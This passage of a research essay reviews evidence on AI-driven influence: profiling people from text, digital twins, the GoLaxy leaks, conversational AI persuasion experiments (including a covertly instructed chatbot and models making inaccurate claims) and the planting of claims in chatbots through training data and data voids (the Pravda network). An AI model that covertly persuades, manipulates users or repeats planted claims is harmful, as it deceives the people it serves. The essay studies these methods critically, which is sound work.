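RAID's designers tried to fill those gaps. One part of the software inferred each enemy team's mood and goals from its behaviour, another modelled the battle as a game to work out both sides' likely moves, and another looked for feints and hidden forces. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005. A commander fought simulated urban battles against five experienced wargamers who played the insurgents. He fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID's predictions and once with a staff of four experts. The wargamers didn't know which he was using.

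The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs of battles. This is weak evidence, since RAID would win at least 11 of 18 about 24% of the time if it and the staff were equally good. In the second experiment the average scores were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, a difference significant only at the 81% level (researchers usually require 95%). RAID did better than the staff on individual predictions. The staff's estimates of where enemy teams would go were on average twice as far off as RAID's, and RAID detected demoralised teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. It detected four of nine feints, and the staff detected three. In one battle RAID identified a "cowardly" team on the commander's flank, so he left the flank exposed and kept advancing, and the team never attacked.

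The conditions were easy, though. Both sides could see every unit on the map, RAID looked only 30 minutes ahead, and the moods it detected were roles the organisers had assigned to some of the insurgent teams. It also recommended moves for the commander's own troops, not messages for the insurgents, so it predicted what an opponent would do without trying to give him grounds for a decision. But the experiments did test whether someone who acted on the predictions got better results, while most research on language models only tests whether a prediction matches what a person said.

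RAID needed positions and movements in a machine-readable format and couldn't use written or spoken reports, but language models can read speeches, posts and interviews. Researchers have used these models to infer traits from a person's writing, simulate how a group would answer a survey, and predict one particular person's answers.

### Inferring traits from writing

Psychologists often describe personality by five traits, the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To test a model, researchers compare its estimates with people's questionnaire scores. They usually measure the match by the correlation r, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that Peters and Matz obtained correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 when they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to estimate personality from Facebook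 posts.

The most favourable recent result comes from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They gave seven commercial models people's video diaries or recordings of whatever was on their minds. The models' personality ratings agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as ratings by friends and family usually do, or better. According to the University of Michigan's press release, *Say what’s on your mind*, the sample included more than 160 people, and the study did not itself compare AI with friends or family.

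Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, had much less success with interviews of 518 people. When they asked GPT-5 mini to score each speaker without further training, the correlation was at most 0.16 for any trait. They then trained GPT-4.1 mini on the interviews and questionnaire scores of 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The correlation rose to as much as 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but openness remained unpredictable.

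The higher figures may overstate the trained model's accuracy. The participants came from five earlier studies of firefighters, multiple sclerosis patients, students and others, and each study used its own questions, so the model could have learned to recognise each group and guess its typical score. Training of this kind also requires an interview and a completed questionnaire from each of hundreds of people, and a state is unlikely to have these for foreign ministers.

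People with extreme traits are particularly hard to model. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and three open models answer a personality test as if they were the person who had written a set of Facebook posts. Neither having the posts nor having longer extracts reliably improved the answers, and the models often gave near-average scores even for people at the extremes. This matters for reflexive control because the weak link in a commander's filter may well be something unusual about him.

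Political loyalties are easier to infer. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and a smaller open model could sort American users of two websites into Republicans and Democrats from their posts on subjects such as religion, science and music. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine how many of the model's labels are right with how many members of each party it finds. Guessing would score 0.5 here and perfect sorting 1. GPT-4o scored 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit, though the Reddit users were committed partisans whose comments regularly won approval in a party forum. The model's confidence was also a useful guide to its accuracy, as it scored above 0.8 on the texts it was most confident about and close to chance on those it was least confident about.

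An operation aimed at a public could concentrate on the users whose party the model predicts with high confidence. Predicting party is of little use against a politician, whose party is public knowledge.

### Simulating how a group would answer

Researchers use the term "silicon sampling" for having a language model answer a survey as many invented respondents. The model might answer as a 45-year-old Catholic nurse from Ohio, then as a retired farmer from Iowa, and so on until the researchers have a simulated electorate. If the answers were accurate, a sender could test a message without alerting anyone.

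Language models capture much of how human characteristics go together. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had them fill in nine other psychological questionnaires as those people would. The pattern of correlations between the questionnaires closely matched the human pattern, with an R² above 0.88. But this result is about the population, and a model can reproduce the tendency of anxious people to sleep badly without being able to predict whether a particular anxious person does.

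The simulated respondents are also too alike. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that simulated respondents vary less than real ones, particularly on multiple-choice questions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) adds, in its review of the field, that models caricature social groups and answer too consistently from one question to the next. Real people often combine opinions that don't seem to belong together. The review also cites a finding that an ordinary statistical model, without a language model, matches the best simulated respondents.

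Simulated opinions that vary too little are a practical problem for a sender. Suppose opinions about a foreign country follow a bell curve, and 7% of the public is strongly hostile to it. If the simulated opinions have the right average but only two-thirds of the real spread, the strongly hostile group shrinks to about 1% in the simulation. A simulation with hardly any strongly pro-Western viewers would not have predicted the backlash against Russian television in north-eastern Ukraine.

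Better data on respondents make simulations more accurate on some questions. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, simulated members of a long-running survey panel using their backgrounds and their answers before 2023, then compared the simulated answers with the members' later ones. The simulations came closer to the panel's distribution of answers, especially on stable attributes and values, but remained poor at predicting individuals. They did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst on subjective questions and rare answers. Accuracy also differs between social groups. A Singaporean study cited in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found simulations more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

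### Predicting one person

A "digital twin" is a language model given extensive information about a real person so that it answers as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises two studies that made twins look promising. Park and colleagues built theirs from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. The twins reached a normalised accuracy of 0.83 on a general social survey, or 0.86 with survey answers added, compared with 0.74 for a model given only demographic facts. They reached 0.66 in economic games. The other study, Twin-2K-500, used more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans and reported an accuracy of 0.72, or 0.88 after normalisation.

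Normalised accuracy is a twin's accuracy divided by how well people reproduce their own answers when asked again. In Twin-2K-500, these figures were 0.72 and 0.88, giving a normalised accuracy of about 0.82. Because people don't reproduce their own answers perfectly, even a perfect record of someone's earlier answers would predict their later ones with some errors.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and asked the twins the same questions. They measured accuracy by the distance between each person's answer and their twin's, so a twin that is one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation between the two sets of answers shows whether the twins correctly predict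 which people will give higher answers than others.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, only modestly above the 0.629 scored by random answers. The 500 answers improved the correlation over the demographic facts but did not significantly improve accuracy. The twins' answers were closer to a demographic stereotype than to the answers of the people they represented, and they varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income and for political moderates. Their correlations were lower on political questions.

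Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across the questions for each person. High correlations are easier to get this way, because a model can score well by predicting answers that almost everyone gives, such as that theft is wrong. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, which shows whether a twin captures how one person differs from another.

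Most of this research used models from 2024 and 2025. Much stronger ones are now available, but a better model may not be enough. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their highest correlation in any version of the test was 0.23, from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Jia and Sharma likewise found that results depended more on how people answer a question than on which model the researchers used.

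Such a weak correlation is more useful for targeting a large public than for targeting one person. Suppose a sender uses predictions with a correlation of 0.2 to pick the 10% of a large public who seem most receptive. If both predicted and actual receptiveness follow a bell curve, the chosen people will on average be about 0.35 standard deviations more receptive than the whole public, a gain an advertiser would welcome. When the target is a single minister, the same prediction narrows the range of likely answers by only 2%.

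The people in these studies also cooperated. Twin-2K-500 participants spent almost two and a half hours answering questionnaires, which a foreign minister won't do for an adversary. An adversary can still study a minister's speeches, votes and interviews, which may be better evidence of how the minister makes decisions than a personality test. But ministers choose their words in speeches and interviews for an audience, often with a speechwriter's help.

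### The GoLaxy documents

Documents leaked in 2025 suggested that GoLaxy, a state-linked company founded in 2010 by an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was compiling profiles of politicians on a large scale. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received a link to 399 pages of Chinese documents that April. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), the leaker was apparently an employee angry about pay and working conditions.

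The documents list profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, all Republicans, and GoLaxy claims to track more than 2,000 other American public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers. The documents also describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of social media posts, builds profiles of users and produces messages to suit those users. GoLaxy denied that it had built psychological profiling tools or a network of fake accounts, and said it had not specially collected data on US officials.

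The material on Taiwan is more specific. Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, analysed a GoLaxy database. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), the database holds files on 170 politicians and about 23 million household registration records from closed databases. Taipei Times (2026) reports that it records political figures' party, career, birthplace, residence, education and religion, along with a short biography. Most of these are standard biographical details, similar to the demographic facts that gave Peng and colleagues' models a correlation of 0.145. Other files reportedly cover institutions' attitudes towards China, which would be more relevant to their decisions.

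Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson drew a much stronger conclusion in a New York Times essay, republished in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), where they called AI-driven propaganda "operational, sophisticated and already reshaping how public opinion can be manipulated". But they also wrote that the documents contain no examples of the conversations that GoLaxy's artificial personas supposedly hold with people. The New York Times could not tell from the documents how detailed the American profiles were, whether GoLaxy had used its system to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically, or how effective its campaigns were. Former US officials told the paper they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy operations in the United States.

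Axios could not verify the documents for *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), and they were not yet public. Goldstein and Benson have since released them in *The GoLaxy Documents*, so others can check what the company wrote, though this won't settle whether it was true. In one document, GoLaxy claims that its system "has already produced certain political effects", but a firm seeking government contracts has an obvious reason to write that, as the Social Design Agency did. GoLaxy deleted website pages about its government work after the Times contacted it, which suggests it had ties to hide but doesn't show that its technology works.

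Most of the dated documents come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and GoLaxy's reported Hong Kong campaign in 2020 came two years before ChatGPT. One of GoLaxy's few campaigns with a visible outcome used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, but public opposition still forced the Chinese government to abandon the policy.

### From prediction to steering

Evidence that someone can profile a target does not by itself show that they can steer it, though commentators often assume it does. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a 2025 commentary by Matt Freear, moves from AI's skill at psychological profiling to citizens having their decisions "second-guessed and nudged". Freear also cites experiments in which personalised messages beat general ones, and these are the right kind of evidence for his conclusion.

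Suppose a model correctly predicts that a minister has a 30% chance of voting for sanctions, and the sender wants to lower that chance. A report on the cost to farmers might reduce it to 20%, while a veiled threat might offend the minister and raise it to 50%. The sender can't choose between these messages from the 30% prediction alone, and also needs the model to predict how each message would change the minister's decision.

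Digital twins have done poorly on questions of this kind. Peng and colleagues note that the original Twin-2K-500 twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in humans. In their own studies, twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stick with a preselected option) in a classic experiment, but not in a newly designed one. The classic result was probably in the models' training data, which would not cover a new influence operation against a particular cabinet.

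The twins were also too rational, often giving the correct answer where their human counterparts did not. A sender who uses deception needs to predict the target's mistakes. If the twin correctly identifies a report as forged, the sender may discard it even though it would have fooled the minister.

Personality traits also differ from the grounds for a decision. A high neuroticism score doesn't show which intelligence source a minister trusts or where a general expects the main attack. The Soviet command needed to know the second of these before Operation Bagration. A language model might help an intelligence service find such beliefs in speeches and intercepted papers, but that depends on how well it reads, and good results on personality questionnaires are weak evidence of that.

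## How well conversational AI persuades

Digital twins predict individuals poorly, but a language model can change people's minds with little information about them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Some talked with a model instructed to persuade them, while a comparison group had no persuasive conversation. In an average setting, the persuasion effect was 9.4 points.

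Conversing with a model changed participants' opinions more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, which some participants did instead. The effect of conversation was 41% larger than that of the message for GPT-4o and 52% larger for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its instructions, which lets them compare how much each contributes.

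| Change | Added persuasion effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the older one | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |
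| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of a general instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Model size matters less than post-training. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o only suggests this, because OpenAI did not publish what it had changed. The method with a second model, called a "reward model", is easier to interpret. The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations to identify replies that tended to change minds. At every turn the main model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A state could therefore build a capable persuader without access to the best commercial models.

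The model was most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, a technique that draws out people's own experiences, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the statements in each conversation that a fact-checker could verify. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But this is a correlation across sets of instructions, and telling a model to use facts may also change its tone and the length of its replies.

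### Personal data

A smaller experiment found that personal information had a larger effect. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold a short debate with either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with these details had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human without them. When GPT-4 with the details and the human without them were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the details, GPT-4 did not detectably beat the humans, and having the details did not make humans more persuasive.

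However, only 150 people debated the version of GPT-4 with personal details, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%, rather than 81%. The rules also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage of the debate, so it couldn't overwhelm anyone with facts, which may have made choosing the right argument matter more than usual. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger British experiments, no method of personalisation added more than one point.

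The low value of personal data suggests that profiles of whole populations, which GoLaxy apparently sold, are of limited use for persuasion. It is weaker evidence about detailed profiles of individual ministers.

### Persuasion and accuracy

About 81% of the models' claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals. But changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The share of accurate claims by the newer version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. That version was also about 12.5 points less accurate overall than the older, less persuasive one. Choosing replies with a reward model reduced accuracy by about 2 points.

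The researchers estimated that a system with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It would also make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

False claims don't seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1-405B to make information up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce many supporting claims probably runs short of accurate ones. An operator with a strong case could therefore persuade people with accurate claims.

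### Voters and believers in conspiracy theories

Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change people's preferences between candidates, in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and matched each at random with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the chatbot had instructions to be respectful, use facts and acknowledge the person's views. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. AEI, an American think tank, says this is about four times the average effect of political advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by a little more than 2 points, Smithsonian Magazine reports, and similar chatbots moved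 voters by about 10 points before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

The American effect may be smaller because most voters had already heard the arguments about Trump and Harris, as Kalla and Broockman's work on campaigns would suggest. The figures describe ratings rather than votes.

Arguments about policy persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's character. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates, according to Nature Asia. They made inaccurate claims even though their instructions required them to be truthful, so an operator may spread errors without intending to.

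Much of this research grew out of a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The finding surprised many researchers, who had thought such beliefs met psychological needs and would resist facts. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that language models could also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

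These effects depend on how the operator sets up the model. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that voters moved 3.5 points towards the position of a politically steered model, but detected no effect when the same models discussed the issue without steering.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

In 2025 it was still unclear whether AI could out-persuade skilled, motivated people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against several groups. One group was the best performers in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The most persuasive people could win up to £1,000.

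| Human persuaders | Their persuasion effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

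Debaters usually took 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then made the AI write at about human speed and length, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and participants rated its arguments weaker and said they had learned less. This is better evidence that information matters than the correlations from 2025, because the researchers changed the AI's output directly.

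But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Judging from their own figures, the debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation after coaching, yet they matched an AI that made 12. They may have chosen better arguments. All of these conversations were also in writing, between strangers. The canvassers normally work face to face, and a trusted friend might do better than any of them.

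Participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. An operation meant to produce lasting change would probably have to return to the same people, while one that needs support on a particular day could hold its conversations shortly beforehand.

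### Claims as grounds for a decision

Supplying people with facts from which they draw a conclusion looks a lot like reflexive control. An intelligence service with a single forged report has to know beforehand what will get through a commander's filter. A chatbot has an advantage because it can make dozens of claims in fifteen minutes and needs only a few of them to get through. It also receives each objection before it replies, which gives it the feedback that Chotikul thought a sender could do without.

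It is unclear how much of conversational AI's persuasiveness comes from answering objections. In the British experiments, conversations persuaded people more than static 200-word messages did, but the conversations also contained far more information. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages. In the study of conspiracy beliefs, GPT-4 was given each person's own evidence to refute. That may be one reason it worked so well, but its success doesn't show how well a general refutation would have worked.

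It is also unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list is more likely to include an argument the person finds convincing, or that people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The first two explanations fit the idea of supplying grounds. If the third is right, people barely use the content of the claims, and an adviser who checked each claim would be much harder to persuade.

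### From opinions to actions

People can move a survey slider 10 points towards a policy without deciding or doing anything about it, and most experiments assign them an issue they might never have thought about otherwise.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) also measured actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signatures counted only if participants went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

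These experiments resolve three questions that most of the military cases leave open. The researchers chose the decision beforehand, knew the message arrived, and had a comparison group to show how many people would have signed anyway. In that narrow sense, the experiments are better evidence of reflexive control than the parades or the Moscow siege. But the decision was very easy, since signing took a few moments and cost nothing.

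Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign it. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the techniques. Across settings, effects on opinion and on signing were not significantly correlated. This is weak evidence by itself, because the second experiment compared only eight strategies and their effects on signing were all fairly similar.

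Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. For an influence operation, getting sympathisers to attend a rally is therefore a different task from getting opponents to change sides, and perhaps an easier one.

In the last of the experiments comparing AI with skilled persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

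None of these participants was deciding on behalf of a state. A minister who reads a chatbot's argument for lifting sanctions can ask officials to check it, and would have to defend the decision afterwards. The experiments can't show how much of the effect would remain under those conditions.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In most experiments, researchers pay people to have one conversation about politics with a chatbot and question them immediately afterward. This design could underestimate AI's influence, because people may come to trust a chatbot they use every day, and it has many chances to repeat itself. The design could also overestimate AI's influence, because people rarely ask a chatbot to change their politics.

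Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both possibilities in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

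The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the last question had been a referendum on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert version would have shifted about 1% of the vote and the open conversation 21%. For comparison, Velez and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials in which AI tried to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

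The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. Only 60% of its users ever saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. When it did, it usually wrote about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Adjusting for people who never received an argument raised the estimate only to 0.068. People whose earlier conversations had offered more opportunities received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

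The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Even if the open conversation lost 60% of its effect within a month, as in the 2025 experiments, it would still have about four times the effect of the covert chatbot. The covert chatbot's instructions were also deliberately restrained. A bolder version might have persuaded more people, but it might also have put them off, since even the restrained one made participants more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it.

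These results count against the idea that small nudges in everyday use add up to a large effect, at least over eight weeks and on this issue. They don't show what happens when people openly and repeatedly discuss the same subject with an AI. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of more than 30,000 conversational turns, may help answer this. Its participants discussed one subject, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same model over four weeks. The accompanying paper criticises earlier work for treating attitude change as a single end-point instead of a process.

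Social influence is harder to study. In these experiments one person talks to one persuader, and nobody measures what happens when the person repeats an argument to friends or hears it again from a colleague. Friends could strengthen the effect by agreeing, or cancel it by raising an obvious objection. The AIDS rumour spread largely through people whom the KGB had never contacted, and a trial of individual conversations would miss that kind of spread.

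### Labels and warnings

Telling people that AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a policy message written by GPT-4o. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

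Other studies have found that labels do matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, people agreed with their opponent more when they thought it was an AI, though some may have guessed that it was an AI because its arguments were good.

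A warning about the AI's aim works better than a label. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers and users can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present information selectively. Showing this short warning before the conversation reduced the change in people's views by about half. Also telling participants which side the model would take made no significant difference. The warning had no significant effect on people's trust in AI in general.

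This fits the earlier example of the country with one reserve force, which was easiest to deceive when it misjudged how often the sender gave false warnings. A warning corrects what the target believes about the sender, while a label identifies the author but not the author's aim. Even with a warning, half the persuasive effect remained. Nature Asia notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. A sender's facts are still relevant when people know its aim, and they can't easily check 30 claims during a conversation.

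Accusing a chatbot of political bias makes it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT persuaded people 28% less when they had first read that it was biased against their party, and the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. People who had seen the strongest version of the message also wrote more and argued back more.

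In that experiment, however, the AI was defending the view most experts hold, so the accusation of bias helped people keep their misconceptions. A state that wanted a foreign public to keep a false belief might find it easier to discredit the chatbots that contradict that belief than to build a persuasive chatbot of its own.

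## Reaching people through the chatbots they already use

A persuasive chatbot can only affect people who talk to it. Researchers recruited the participants in the persuasion experiments, but a foreign state has to reach people who never signed up. It can run fake personas that start conversations, plant false material where companies' chatbots will find it, or build its own chatbot or regulate one.

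Personas give the sender the most control. The operator picks the model, its instructions and the people it approaches, and can try again after a failure. But most people ignore strangers online, and platforms delete the fake accounts they catch. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, points out that fake accounts can be harder to detect in languages with little data, although language models are also less reliable in those languages.

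In an experiment that came close to a field test, University of Zurich researchers used invented identities to post more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Draft results suggested that these comments changed minds several times as often as human ones, but the researchers decided not to publish after the forum's moderators protested in April 2025. People go to that forum to hear counterarguments, so persuading them there is much easier than persuading people through unsolicited messages.

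With planted material, the user starts the conversation. About 10% of Americans get news from chatbots and 60% read AI summaries of search results, according to ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. The sender can reach these users but can't control the reply, so it can't make the chatbot argue, answer objections or leave out contrary evidence. The models in the British experiments were instructed to persuade, so the effects found there don't apply to an answer that only repeats a planted claim.

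A state that builds or regulates a chatbot can influence every answer it gives, but those answers only reach people who use it. The state can block foreign competitors at home but not abroad.

### How a planted claim reaches an answer

A planted claim can enter a model through its training data. A program called a crawler copies the web page that contains the claim. A developer filters the collected pages, removes duplicates and trains a model on the rest. If enough of the remaining pages repeat the claim, the model becomes more likely to produce it. This takes months, and the sender can't see whether the page survived the filtering. But if the model learns the claim, the chatbot can repeat it even without searching the web. Researchers call deliberate attempts to influence a model this way "LLM grooming", and some also use the term for planting pages in search results.

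Live search is faster. The chatbot turns the user's question into a search query and writes an answer from the pages a search engine returns. According to the American think tank FDD (2026), Claude uses Brave's search engine, Gemini uses Google's index, and OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google. The sender therefore has to get a page into the search results, as advertisers have tried to do for decades.

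On most subjects a planted page competes with thousands of others, but in a data void it has little competition. If someone asks whether American laboratories are developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a search finds years of articles debunking the idea, but a search on whether the Pentagon supervises 13 such laboratories in Armenia may find only pages that make the claim. A sender can also create a void by inventing a subject. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) did this with invented claims, for example that small aircraft are always red.

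### The Pravda network

The dispute over planting is mostly about the Pravda network, several hundred websites that repost pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) links it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, argued that the network was deliberately trying to influence chatbots rather than human readers. Their evidence of intent includes a talk in Moscow in which John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda there, said that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The talk shows that a propagandist had the idea, but not that the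 network's owners were acting on it.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, on 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%. In its 2024 audit, NewsGuard asked about each story in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the story was true, and with a request meant to produce disinformation. The 2025 percentages are consistent with the same design, which would give 450 answers. If so, NewsGuard was posing as a propagandist in a third of the prompts. When a chatbot writes a false article in response to such a prompt, its safeguards have failed, but it hasn't deceived the person who asked.

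Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three covered widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. They counted a failure only when the chatbot confirmed a false claim, which happened in 21 of 416 answers, or 5%. Thirty-four answers, almost all from Copilot, cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the site to support the claim.

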